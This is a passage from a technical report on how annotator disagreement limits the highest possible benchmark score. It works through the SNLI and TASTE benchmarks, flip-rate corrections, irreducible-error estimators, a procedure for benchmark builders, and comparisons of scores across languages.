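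The bound for the model also assumes that, when the gold label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as to repeat the mistake. Its benchmark score then gains no more from repeated mistakes than it loses from correct answers marked wrong, so its true accuracy is at least as high as that score. If the score is higher than the limit for people, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

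| Task | Limit for the average annotator | Cautious limit | Best model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, natural language inference | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% |
| SST, sentiment in two categories | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| SST, sentiment in five categories | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% |

After allowing for the size of each test set, Xu and colleagues had over 99.9% confidence in the result for inference but only 62% for two-category sentiment.

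The assumption about copied mistakes is the weaker of the two. It held when the researchers tested it on images in which people had to find the most common colour or shape. The models in that test, however, had learned from computer-generated images with known answers, while the inference and sentiment models had learned from human labels, including whatever mistakes annotators tend to share. Suppose 60% of annotators misunderstand a slang term. A model that copies their mistake will match a random annotator 60% of the time, while a model that understands the term will match one only 40% of the time, so the wrong answer gets the better score. The researchers recommend checking the assumptions against a small set of reliably correct labels where possible.

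Assuming one true label is a bigger problem for inference. The parachute item on which 100 annotators split evenly has no obvious true label. If we defined the true label as the most popular one, the average annotator's accuracy would be C, the ceiling under the random-annotator rule, and √A would be the upper bound on C derived earlier. But a model that always gave the most popular label would score 100%. It would count as superhuman on the 70–30 comment just for predicting what most readers think.

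The SNLI result still supports the narrower claim that the best model predicted the majority label more often than a typical annotator gave it. Squaring the 87.9% limit gives an average agreement between annotators of about 77%. At that level of agreement, no model could match a randomly chosen annotator more than about 88% of the time on average. The best model could score 91.9% because SNLI's gold labels are majority votes.

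### The 77% in TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task on which experts often disagree. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested, matched the gold label in 60% of 92 pairs. Experienced researchers would match it in an estimated 77% of pairs, but that figure is not the highest score a model could reach.

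Ten researchers scored model-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each set of three. They discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Two proposals could enter the benchmark as a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the gold label. TASTE therefore measures agreement with a single annotator on each pair. That annotator is not a random member of the group, since three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels.

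Baig and colleagues based the human estimate on the two researchers who had scored each proposal without discussing it with the researcher behind the gold label. In 74 of the pairs, the proposals answered different research questions, and often none of these other researchers had scored both. The team therefore drew one researcher's score at random for each proposal and treated the higher-scoring proposal as the human choice. In the other 18 pairs, the proposals answered the same question, so the team used the preferences of researchers who had scored both. The human choices matched the gold label 77% of the time, excluding seven ties.

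The 77% measures agreement between people, and the best score any model could reach is at least that high, apart from sampling error. Suppose a share r of the researchers who might have set the gold label would prefer the first proposal, and the human choice favours it with probability h. The human choice then matches the gold label with probability rh + (1 − r)(1 − h). This is at most the larger of r and 1 − r, which is the best any model could do.

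The upper bound for yes/no questions doesn't apply, because it requires both judgments to come from the same population. The gold labels came only from confident researchers who saw a wide gap in quality, while the human choices came from researchers with any level of confidence. If the confident researchers all agreed with each other, a model could in principle score 100%, even though other researchers matched them only 77% of the time.

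The 77% also depends on how one measures it.

| Measure of human agreement with the gold label | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other researchers' scores, ties left out | 85 | 77% |
| The same, with ties counted as half right | 92 | 75% |
| Only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals | 50 | 83% |
| Without the four proposals that appear most often | 52 | 70% |

Fable 5 scored 62% on the 52 pairs in the last row, which narrows its gap with the researchers from 17 points to eight. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

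The 77% also depends heavily on selection and discussion. Before discussion, researchers who had compared the same proposals agreed only 53% of the time, close to chance. In an online thread about *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked over their judgments but the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

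A model might also score higher by learning the tastes of the few people who set the labels. When Baig and colleagues included examples of the researchers' other judgments, Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, although Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on which techniques a particular researcher liked. That could be a good way to predict the researcher's label, but the benchmark isn't meant to measure it.

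Disagreement among researchers is not the main reason for Fable 5's low score. In 63 of the 92 pairs, most comparisons with other researchers' scores supported the gold label. A model that had learned what these researchers generally value should have done very well on those pairs, but Fable 5 matched the label on only 64% of them. It did worst on the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question. When it could see the question, it matched the label on 31% of them, against 82% for the researchers. It seems to have favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, although it was instructed to judge the proposals on their content.

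## Estimating the ceiling from real annotations

Calculating the ceiling requires knowing what share of the annotator population would give each label to each item. Developers have labels from only a few people, and some of those labels are accidental errors. Having few annotators makes the ceiling look too high, while counting these errors as real disagreement makes it look too low.

Suppose readers are evenly divided over whether a comment is toxic, so that no model can match a random reader more than half the time. Three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time and otherwise split 2–1. The largest observed share therefore averages

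0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75

Developers who put the observed shares into the ceiling formula would conclude that a model could score 75% on such comments.

| True split | True largest share | Average observed with 3 annotators | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 70–30 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 95–5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The bias is negligible when nearly everyone agrees on a comment. But with three annotators, a comment that splits people 50–50 looks almost the same as one that splits them 70–30, although their ceilings are 20 points apart.

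Slips have the opposite effect and lower the estimated ceiling. Suppose 80% of readers consider a comment toxic, but everyone clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. "Toxic" then gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the labels. Even with a huge panel, the estimated ceiling would be 74%, although a model could match 80% of readers' actual opinions.

The two biases can cancel out by chance. With only three annotators, the largest observed share for this comment averages 81%, which is nearly right. Collecting more labels would move the estimate towards 74% and make it less accurate.

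If the benchmark scores models against the labels people gave, 74% is the correct ceiling, because no model can predict a slip. Slips need to be removed only if the aim is to match people's considered answers.

### The disagreement deconvolution

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) propose removing slips by scoring models against each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times. The flip rate, f, is the chance that a label differs from its annotator's primary label.

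Nobody can observe primary labels, but developers can see how often people contradict themselves. On a yes-or-no question, someone who labels an item twice gives the same answer if neither label flipped or if both did. The self-disagreement rate, r, is therefore

r = 1 − [(1 − f)² + f²] = 2f − 2f²

and solving for f gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a set of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, with four to ten annotators per comment. The set includes about 100,000 repeated labels, but very few comments have more than two. They therefore grouped the comments into 20 bands by the share of annotators who chose "toxic", and calculated one flip rate per band. In the 55–60% band, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a flip rate of (1 − √0.418) / 2 ≈ 0.177 (the paper reports 0.176).

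The next step is to correct the votes. The method assumes that when a label flips, it is equally likely to become any of the other labels. If there are K labels and a share p of annotators chose a particular one, its estimated share of primary labels is

p* = (p − f/(K − 1)) / (1 − Kf/(K − 1))

With two labels, this becomes (p − f) / (1 − 2f). For a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic, it gives (0.6 − 0.177) / (1 − 0.354) ≈ 0.65 for "toxic" and 0.35 for "not toxic".

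The paper reports 54% and 28% for this example and describes the other 18% as non-primary labels. Those numbers don't follow from its formula, which always gives two shares that add up to 100%. The difference has little practical effect, because the procedure discards the 18%, which leaves a 66–34 split between the other two shares.

If a label's share is smaller than the flip rate, the formula gives a negative number. The method then sets that share to zero and treats the item as unanimous, even when a small minority of annotators firmly believes that label is right.

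Finally, Gordon and colleagues draw about ten labels per item from the corrected shares and score the model against all of them. To see how high scores could go, they use an oracle classifier, an imaginary model that always gives the majority answer. It gets a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark, where the majority answer is the gold label, but scores 65% on the 65–35 comment.

| Task | Measure | Oracle's score on raw labels | Oracle's score on primary labels | How the researchers estimated flips |
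|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 | Repeated labels |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% | Repeated labels |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% | Predicted labels |
| Word senses | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% | Predicted labels |
| Objects in images | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% | Predicted labels |

Using a single gold label barely lowers the ceiling for word senses, but lowers it much more for credibility and toxicity. On adult content, removing flips hardly changed the score, so nearly all of the disagreement seems to come from annotators who consistently apply different standards.

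### What the toxicity figure means

ROC AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher toxicity score to a randomly chosen "toxic" example than to a randomly chosen "not toxic" one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The oracle scored 0.734, far below the 0.95 that published models had reached on the ordinary version of this benchmark. The main reason is that many "toxic" labels come from people in the minority. The oracle answers "not toxic" whenever most people would, so it found only 49% of the "toxic" labels.

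Gordon and colleagues call the oracle's results the highest scores that any classifier could receive. That is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks comments. Suppose 10% of people find each comment in one half of a dataset toxic, and 40% find each comment in the other half toxic. The oracle labels every comment "not toxic", so all its scores tie and its ROC AUC is 0.50. A model that ranked the second half above the first would reach 0.70. The oracle's 0.734 therefore shows how poorly majority answers represent individual readers, but a model that estimates the share of people who object could score higher.

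Their test of a real model has a similar anomaly. The model found 49.9% of the "toxic" primary labels, slightly more than the oracle, but only 51% of its "toxic" answers were correct, compared with 77% of the oracle's. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 on the ordinary labels to 0.726 on the primary ones.

### How far to trust the flip rate

Three of the five datasets had no repeated labels. For these, Gordon and colleagues used a technique from recommendation systems to predict each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators, and counted wrong predictions as flips. But a prediction can also be wrong because an annotator holds an unusual view, so this method tends to overcount flips.

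Both methods were possible on two datasets. For toxicity, the average flip rate was 16.3% when estimated from predictions and 12.2% when estimated from repeated labels. For adult content, the rates were 22.6% and 5.4%. For word senses, the prediction method gave an average flip rate of 10%, although 98.7% of the raw labels matched the majority answer, so few of them could have been slips. The credibility result deserves particular caution because it depends on a predicted flip rate of 30% and only 50 articles.

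The researchers validated the method on 577 Jigsaw comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times. They treated each person's most frequent answer as the primary label, then tried to recover the results from one random label per person. The correction brought the oracle's accuracy 27% closer to the target and its ROC AUC 36% closer, so most of the gap remained.

The estimate of the flip rate itself was more accurate. Annotators departed from their most frequent answer 10.1% of the time, and the estimate from repeated labels was 11.2%. The real gap may be even smaller, because when someone gives only three answers, two of them can be slips, which makes the observed rate slightly too low. If each person gave exactly three answers, an observed rate of 10.1% would imply a true flip rate of about 11.4%.

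Applying one flip rate to a whole band of comments also causes errors. Suppose half the annotators never flip and the other half flip 30% of the time. Their average flip rate is 15%, but their average self-disagreement rate is 21%, which the formula converts to a flip rate of 12%. Annotators who remember their earlier answers contradict themselves less, which also makes the estimated flip rate too low.

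If an annotator misreads the guidelines the same way both times, their primary label is stable and the method keeps the error. An annotator torn between two answers may accept either, but a model gets credit only for the one they would give slightly more often. The assumption that flips are random is also unrealistic for rating scales, where a person who means 4 is more likely to click 5 than 1.

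Most importantly, the method doesn't correct the bias from having few annotators and can make it worse. For a 50–50 comment with three annotators, applying the method with a flip rate of 10% raises the average largest share from 0.75 to 0.78, further from the true 0.50.

### Averaging the smaller share

For yes-or-no questions, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, estimate the irreducible error directly as

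E = (1/N) Σ min(c_i, 1 − c_i)

where c_i is the share of people who would answer "yes" to item i. This is one minus the ceiling for matching a random annotator.

This calculation requires neither a model nor the text of the items. A hospital could do it using doctors' stated confidence in their diagnoses, without storing patient records. If the shares are exact, 1,000 randomly chosen items are enough to estimate the irreducible error to within about two percentage points at least 95% of the time.

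In practice the shares come from small panels, and the smaller share of a small panel underestimates the error on average. When the population splits 60–40 on a comment, the smaller share among three annotators averages 24% instead of 40%. Ishida and colleagues prove that this bias disappears if developers know which answer most of the population would give. Developers can then use the share of annotators who chose the other answer, even when those annotators are the majority of the panel. For the same comment, that share averages 40%.

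Developers rarely know which answer most annotators would give on close items, but they can choose an answer using some annotators and test it on others. With ten annotators, they can hold out each person in turn and check whether that person's label matches the majority of the other nine. On a comment that would split annotators in general 70–30, it matches 66% of the time on average. A model could give the same answer as the panel of nine, so this estimate can't exceed the ceiling on average. The largest share among all ten annotators averages 71%, so the two estimates bracket the true ceiling of 70%.

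### A model that beat the estimated ceiling

Ishida and colleagues tested their estimate of the minimum error rate on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that each have about 50 human labels. They merged the ten kinds of object into two categories, such as animals and artifacts, in four different ways. In all four, an image model called Vision Transformer had a lower error rate than the estimated minimum.

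A mismatch between two sets of labels was a more likely explanation for the model's result than overfitting to the test images, which the researchers had suspected first. The model's error was also below the estimated minimum on a fresh set of similar images and on a version of the test set without duplicates from the training data. The benchmark's gold labels came from image searches that had found the photographs at full size, but the 50 annotators saw versions only 32 pixels wide, so they were less certain. When the researchers scored the model against labels drawn from those annotators, its error was equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

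The same mistake is easy to make with text. If the original annotators saw a whole conversation but a later panel saw only one comment, the later panel's disagreement doesn't determine the ceiling for the original labels.

On a set of clothing images, the same method estimated the irreducible error at 3.5%. A fairly ordinary model had an error of 3.9% against randomly drawn human labels, so it had little room for improvement.

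Ishida and colleagues also applied the method to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They converted reviewers' average scores into probabilities of acceptance and estimated an irreducible error of between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. This is the minimum share of decisions that someone who saw only the average scores would mispredict, not the share that the conference got wrong. Someone who had also read the papers might do better.

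### Distorted shares

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, examined how quickly the small-panel bias shrinks. They proved that the estimated error is never too high on average, and that for an item with a "yes" share of q and m annotators, it is too low by at most

q(1 − q) / (m|2q − 1|) or √(π/2m), whichever is smaller

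Doubling the number of annotators roughly halves this limit for lopsided items, but evenly divided items need four times as many annotators for the same reduction. Most real datasets contain both kinds, so extra labels are most valuable on divided items. For CIFAR-10H, where people rarely disagree about the merged categories, Ushio and colleagues show that the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points. The earlier analysis guaranteed only that it was below 56 points.

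They then looked at shares that are wrong for reasons other than small panels, as with the shrunken photographs. A language model's estimate of how many people would find a comment toxic could be wrong in a similar way. They correct these shares using one trustworthy label per item, drawn from the population of interest.

Ushio and colleagues show that making the shares well calibrated isn't enough to estimate the irreducible error correctly. Shares are well calibrated when, for example, 70% of the items with a share of 0.7 have the trustworthy label "yes". Suppose everyone agrees that half the comments are toxic and the other half are not. Giving every comment a share of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of them are toxic, but it implies an irreducible error of 50% when the true value is zero.

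They recommend isotonic calibration, which also uses the order of the distorted shares:

1. Sort the items from the lowest distorted share to the highest.
2. Find the sequence of corrected shares that never decreases and comes closest to the trustworthy labels, as measured by squared error.
3. Average the smaller of each corrected share and its complement, as before.

For example, suppose six sorted comments have the trustworthy labels no, no, yes, no, yes, yes. The corrected shares are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, because the two middle labels are out of order and have to share a value. The estimated error is (0.5 + 0.5) / 6 ≈ 17%. Six comments are far too few for a real estimate, but the calculation is the same for thousands.

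This works if the distortion preserves the order of the items. A panel that pulls every share towards 50% still preserves that order. A language model that recognizes insults but misses sarcasm would place sarcastic comments too low, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Small panels also change the order by chance.

Nobody knows the true irreducible error of a real dataset, so Ushio and colleagues tested the methods by adding known amounts of random noise to the labels and checking whether the estimates rose by the right amount. On all three parts of ChaosNLI, isotonic calibration ranked second among ten methods, each time behind a different winner. That makes it a sensible default, though the theory applies only to questions with two possible answers.

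### How much of an emotion classifier's error is irreducible?

Inoshita, whose study produced the two error estimates for GoEmotions, asked whether emotion classifiers had already reached their limit. The paper uses "ceiling" to mean the irreducible error, so its "ceiling" of 0.258 is, in this report's terms, an irreducible error of 25.8% and a ceiling of 74.2%.

The study randomly split each comment's annotators into two groups. It used one group's labels to estimate the irreducible error and the other's to score the classifier. Using the same labels for both would let chance variation in those labels affect both figures. But the split left an average of only 2.3 annotators per comment for estimating the error.

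Inoshita then compared three estimates of the irreducible error: a low one from the observed shares, a high one from the NSB estimator, and one from a prior shared across the whole dataset.

The study also tried to remove noise by assuming that each annotator responds to the comment most of the time and otherwise picks a label at random, either evenly or according to how common each label is. Because each annotator labels many comments, the method can estimate each person's noise rate without anyone labelling a comment twice.

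The classifier was a small public model with an accuracy of 61% on seven groups of emotions, which is an error of 38.8%.

| Method | Irreducible error | Ceiling | Irreducible error ÷ classifier's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed shares after noise removal | 15% | 85% | 0.39 |
| Observed shares | about 20% | about 80% | about 0.52 |
| Shared prior | 38% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Highest estimate | 40% | 60% | 1.03 |

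With the emotions merged into four groups instead of seven, the lowest ratio was 0.38. So the same classifier is either far below the ceiling or already at it, depending on the method. A ratio of 1.03 would mean the classifier had beaten the best possible model. Inoshita treats such a result as a warning that the estimate is too high or that test labels have leaked into training, not as evidence of superhuman ability.

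To avoid picking a convenient method, the study reports only claims that hold under the least favourable combination of estimator, noise removal and sampling error. The lowest ratio was 0.3375 when the noise-removal settings and the random split were also varied. The only claim that met this standard is that at least about 33% of this classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible.

That percentage depends on the classifier as well as the task. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, had an error of 53%, so the same irreducible error accounted for a smaller share of its mistakes (at least 29% under the default settings). A better model would have a higher share. Converting the share back to an absolute error rate is more useful for comparing future models. With seven groups, the lowest ratio of about 0.345 implies an irreducible error of at least 13%, so the ceiling is no higher than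 about 87%.

Simulations support reporting a range. Inoshita generated 100 artificial datasets with a known ceiling of 73.9%. The table shows the average estimates.

| Estimator | 3 labels per item | 5 labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| Observed shares | 81.1% | 78.3% |
| Shared prior | 73.8% | 73.6% |
| NSB | 67.5% | 69.9% |

The true value was always between the observed-share and NSB estimates. The shared-prior estimate was almost exactly right on average, but this was an easy test because the artificial data came from the same family of distributions that the prior assumes. Even so, the estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time with three labels and 89% with five.

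Noise removal did much worse. In a simulation with as few labels per comment as GoEmotions, it estimated a noise rate of 38% when the true rate was 21%. It ranked the annotators well from careful to careless, but it counted a lot of real disagreement as noise. With 15 labels per item, the error in the estimated noise rate became small.

This also weakens Inoshita's inference that much of the disagreement over irony is noise. Noise removal raised the ceiling from 79% to 86% for irony and from 83% to 86% for offensive language. But those datasets have about five annotators per item, so the method may again have removed real disagreement. It is safer to treat the higher figures as upper limits on the ceiling than as estimates of it.

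### Ratings instead of categories

When people rate items on a scale, developers often score a model by how well its ratings correlate with the average human rating. Even a perfect model would have a correlation below 1, because an average of a few people's ratings is noisy. If R is the reliability of that average, the ceiling on the correlation is √R.

*SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meaning, found that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when people saw the items alone, and 25 to 29 when they saw them in context. The ceiling at that reliability is √0.90 ≈ 0.95. By the Spearman–Brown formula, eight raters would give a ceiling of about 0.91 for items seen alone and 0.85 for items in context.

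This formula assumes the same number of raters for every item. *Rho-Perfect* (2026) proposes a version for datasets in which some items have more ratings, or more disagreement, than others. For essay grading, *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) finds that agreement between two human graders again falls below the ceiling, and that the gap is larger when the graders are less consistent.

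### A procedure for benchmark builders

Suppose developers are building a toxicity benchmark with yes-or-no labels. They can estimate its ceiling before they label the whole dataset.

1. Choose the annotator population and the scoring rule. Decide whether models should match the labels people give or the labels they would give on reflection. Show annotators the same text and context that the models will see.

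2. Pick 200 comments at random and have 20 people label each one. Harvey and colleagues recommend including an option for items that nobody could label, so that annotators don't have to guess. Publish the number of such items and score them separately.

3. Ask some annotators to label a random selection again about two weeks later, mixed in with new comments. With 500 repeated labels, the developers can estimate a self-disagreement rate of 30% to within about four points. They should calculate it separately for clear and divided comments.

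4. Calculate a low and a high estimate of the ceiling for the labels as given. For the low one, hold out each annotator in turn and check how often the majority of the others matches that person's label. For the high one, average the largest observed shares. Suppose that 70% of comments really split 92–8 and 30% split 60–40, so the true ceiling is 82.4%. The two estimates will average 81.3% and 83.0%. If the benchmark's gold labels are majority votes of five, hold out five people at a time and predict their majority instead.

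5. Correct for flips if the aim is to match considered labels. Suppose annotators contradict themselves on 10% of clear comments and 30% of divided ones. The flip rates are then about 5% and 18%. Applying (score − f) / (1 − 2f) to each group of comments raises the range from 81–83% to about 86–89%. The developers can convert a model's score the same way, again group by group.

6. Repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the 200 comments. The choice of comments alone adds an uncertainty of about two points either way in this example, so a larger pilot may be worthwhile if the leading models are close to the ceiling.

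7. Publish both ranges, the individual labels and the repeated labels, and compare each model's score with the range for the same kind of label. A model that matches 82% of the labels as given has no measurable room for improvement on this benchmark. It would be a mistake to compare its 82% with the 86–89% range and conclude that it still had several points to gain.

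## Comparing scores across languages

A model can score higher in one language than in another and still be further from the highest score possible in that language. Suppose a model scores 75% on a Finnish toxicity benchmark and 80% on a Greek one. If Finnish readers disagree so often that no model could score above 76%, while the Greek ceiling is 95%, the model can gain only 1 more point in Finnish but 15 in Greek.

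Suppose the benchmarks behind these invented figures compare the model's label with that of one random reader, and readers either all agree on a comment or split evenly. On an evenly split comment, either label matches half the readers, so the model's choice doesn't affect its expected score.

| | Finnish | Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 75% | 80% |
| Ceiling | 76% | 95% |
| Comments that split readers evenly | 48% | 10% |
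| Model's accuracy on the other comments | 98% | 83% |

The model mislabels 2% of the clear Finnish comments and 17% of the clear Greek ones. Equal scores would be just as misleading, because if the model had scored 75% in both languages, it would be one point below the ceiling in Finnish but 20 points below it in Greek.

### Four causes of a gap

A difference between two languages' scores can come from the model or from three features of the benchmark.

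| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model's skill | The model knows less Greek than Finnish | Test it on the same texts in both languages, with the same labels |
| Ambiguity of the texts | The Finnish comments are short and sarcastic, the Greek ones long and blunt | Compare ceilings, using similar annotators and the same number of labels per text |
| Annotator population | Students labelled the Finnish comments, a national panel the Greek ones | Have a second, matched panel label some of the texts |
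| Labelling procedure | Finnish labels need two votes out of three, Greek labels two out of five | Rebuild both sets of gold labels under one rule |

If developers can estimate the ceilings well, comparing each score with its own ceiling accounts for differences in ambiguity, annotators and procedure, but not in difficulty. A Greek comment can have one clear meaning and still depend on rare slang, so a model could be further from the Greek ceiling because the Greek comments are harder.

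### Emotions in 28 languages

All four causes probably contribute to the gaps between languages in *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a collection of nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages. Fluent speakers marked every emotion they thought the writer of a text might have felt and rated the intensity of each from 0 (absent) to 3 (high). Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, had an average F-score of 0.80 in Hindi, 0.56 in English and 0.25 in Yoruba.

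The model probably doesn't understand Hindi much better than English. The English texts are social media posts, while the Hindi ones are mostly emotional sentences that annotators wrote on a given topic, such as family. Close to 80% of the Hindi test texts have only one label, which Muhammad and colleagues give as a reason for the high scores.

The low Yoruba score is harder to interpret. The model probably knows less Yoruba, but the Yoruba texts come from the news, and only three people labelled them, compared with 122 for English.

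Comparing Mozambican Portuguese with Emakhuwa, another language of Mozambique, comes close to isolating the model's skill. The Emakhuwa texts are checked translations of the Portuguese ones, and they seem to have kept the Portuguese labels, since the two sets have identical reliability scores. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.40 in Portuguese and 0.20 in Emakhuwa, and three of the other four models also lost close to half their score. Neither the annotators nor the labelling procedure can explain that gap. Unless translation made the emotions much harder to recognize, the models are worse at Emakhuwa.

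The labelling procedure differs between languages even though the written rule is the same. An emotion becomes part of the gold label if at least two annotators mark it and its average intensity is above 0.5. Suppose 30% of speakers would see anger in a text and would all rate it as moderate (2).

| Annotators per text | Languages with this number | Chance that the gold label includes anger |
|---|---|---|
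| 2 | Tatar | 9% |
| 3 | Yoruba, Swahili, Igbo and others | 22% |
| 5 | Chinese, Ukrainian, Hausa and others | 47% |

A text with two annotators gets an anger label only if both see anger, but a text with five needs only two who do. A model that always reported anger in such texts would therefore be right about five times as often in Chinese as in Tatar, even if speakers of both languages felt the same way about the texts. The effect depends on how intense the anger is. If people saw only mild anger and rated it 1, three of the five annotators would have to mark it for the average to exceed 0.5, and the chance of an anger label would fall to 16%.

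Muhammad and colleagues published the individual labels, so other researchers can correct for this by drawing three annotators at random for each text and applying the rule again. Every language except Tatar has at least three labels per text.

### One annotator or several

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) examines how annotators affect scores in 13 sets of tweets, one of which combined Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. Annotators labelled more than 1.6 million tweets as negative, neutral or positive. Some tweets were labelled twice by the same person and some by different people, so the researchers could measure self-agreement and agreement between annotators. They then trained a classifier on each set using support vector machines, which predate modern language models, so the classifiers' scores are now only of historical interest.

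| Language | Annotators | Same person, twice | Two people | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 78.2% | 67.5% | 63.9% |
| Polish | 8 | 81.1% | 61.4% | 62.6% |
| Slovenian | 7 | 70.8% | 59.7% | 53.8% |
| Bulgarian | 18 | 79.1% | 51.0% | 54.5% |
| German | 5 | 81.4% | 49.7% | 61.0% |
| Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian | 13 | 76.4% | 49.7% | 55.9% |
| Spanish | 5 | 57.6% | 45.1% | 53.1% |
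| Albanian | 13 | 57.8% | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| Russian | 1 | 79.5% | – | 60.3% |
| Slovak | 1 | 76.2% | – | 68.4% |
| Hungarian | 1 | 74.4% | – | 67.0% |
| Swedish | 1 | 74.0% | – | 61.6% |
| Portuguese | 1 | 68.0% | – | 50.7% |

The paper's main hypothesis was that agreement between annotators is roughly an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie and colleagues later showed with simulations that this is wrong, and the table already contains counterexamples. The classifier's accuracy was higher than the agreement between two people in six of the eight languages or groups with both figures. By Krippendorff's alpha, which the researchers preferred because it accounts for chance agreement and the order of the labels, the classifier scored higher in four, though only slightly in two of those.

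Comparing self-agreement with agreement between annotators is still useful. German annotators repeated their own labels 81% of the time but matched each other only 50% of the time. Two people labelled over 90% of the German tweets. One was less consistent than the other, and Mozetič and colleagues treat the low agreement as a problem of annotation quality. But both agreed with themselves far more than the German annotators agreed with each other, so the two probably also applied different standards.

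The problem with the Spanish labels was mainly carelessness or indecision. More than 95% of the tweets were labelled by one person, whose self-agreement alpha was only 0.24. The Spanish classifier's alpha was 0.11, against 0.52 for English, but with labels this inconsistent, the gap is not evidence that sentiment is harder to recognize in Spanish.

Serbian and Croatian are so similar that the researchers had trouble telling them apart in short tweets. When they trained a separate classifier for each language, the Croatian one reached an alpha of 0.59 and the Serbian one only about 0.33. A single, consistent annotator labelled all the Croatian tweets, while 11 people labelled the Serbian ones and often disagreed. The topics of the tweets may also have differed, but the gap is much more likely due to the annotators than to the languages.

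But the Croatian result is not necessarily better, because a classifier can score well on a benchmark with one annotator by learning that person's habits. The same applies to the five languages in the table that had only one annotator. A second Hungarian annotator might have disagreed with the first as often as the Germans disagreed with each other, and the published score would not reflect this.

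### A default that favoured one annotator

Developers can follow the same written procedure in every language and still produce labels in different ways. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, found this in the records of a benchmark of 24,939 customer-service prompts in six languages, which tests whether systems can find personal data such as names and phone numbers.

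Two annotators independently marked the personal data in nearly every prompt. A third reading was supposed to settle their disagreements but did not cover all of them. For the disagreements left unsettled, the software kept the first annotator's version in 98.7% of cases, a default that no description of the benchmark mentioned. This happened on 10.6% of all prompts, ranging from 4.2% in Chinese to 16.5% in Arabic. The gold label in those cases reflected only one annotator's view, although the other had disagreed.

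The third reading also varied by language, covering 25% of Polish prompts but 61% of Hindi ones, including about 40% of the Hindi prompts on which the annotators had already agreed. Kulshreshtha and colleagues could not explain why.

Most disagreements were about where an item began and ended. For example, one annotator might mark "Dr. Anna Berg" and another only "Anna Berg". When both marked the same characters, they agreed on the type of data about 97% of the time. But the benchmark counts only exact matches as correct, so a small difference in convention is scored as a complete miss.

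To measure the effect on scores, the researchers used a sample of 2,628 prompts that an expert had also labelled from scratch. They scored each annotator's work as if it were a model's output, first against the benchmark's gold labels and then against the expert's. The table gives F-scores out of 100 for the first annotator's work. The percentages in the second column are for the whole benchmark.

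| Language | First annotator's version kept by default | Score against the gold labels | Score against the expert's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 9.0% | 90.3 | 82.7 |
| Portuguese | 11.3% | 94.8 | 90.1 |
| Polish | 8.2% | 89.4 | 85.8 |
| Swedish | 14.5% | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| Chinese | 4.2% | 94.3 | 87.3 |
| Arabic | 16.5% | 86.5 | 80.9 |
| All | 10.6% | 91.6 | 86.7 |

Scoring against the expert's labels instead of the gold labels lowered the first annotator's overall score by 4.95 points and the second annotator's by 2.00, although neither annotator's work had changed. The largest drop was 7.55 points, for the first annotator in Hindi. The change also reversed the annotators' order in Hindi, where the first led by 4.0 points on the gold labels but trailed by 1.3 on the expert's. The 1.3-point deficit could easily be due to chance, but the 5.3-point swing was statistically significant.

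The table also shows that the choice of labels can change how two languages compare. The first annotator's work scores slightly higher in Hindi than in Swedish on the gold labels, but six points lower on the expert's labels. The Swedish figures are too uncertain to establish a real reversal, since the change in the Swedish score could plausibly be up to seven points in either direction. But someone who saw only one column would not know that the order was in doubt.

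Kulshreshtha and colleagues attribute the effect to the default, but this seems to be only part of the explanation. Chinese had the fewest defaults but the second-largest drop, and the second annotator's Chinese score also fell, by six points. Both annotators had an advantage on the gold labels because about 95% of the sampled labels were exact copies of one of their versions. The default mainly explains why the first annotator gained more.

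This makes the result partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge. They tried to check this using only prompts where the gold label copied neither annotator, but there were just 135, too few to be conclusive. A model's score might move less, because the gold labels don't come from its own answers. The score could still be unfairly raised if the model's answers happened to match the first annotator's habits, such as including titles in names.

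### What translation changes

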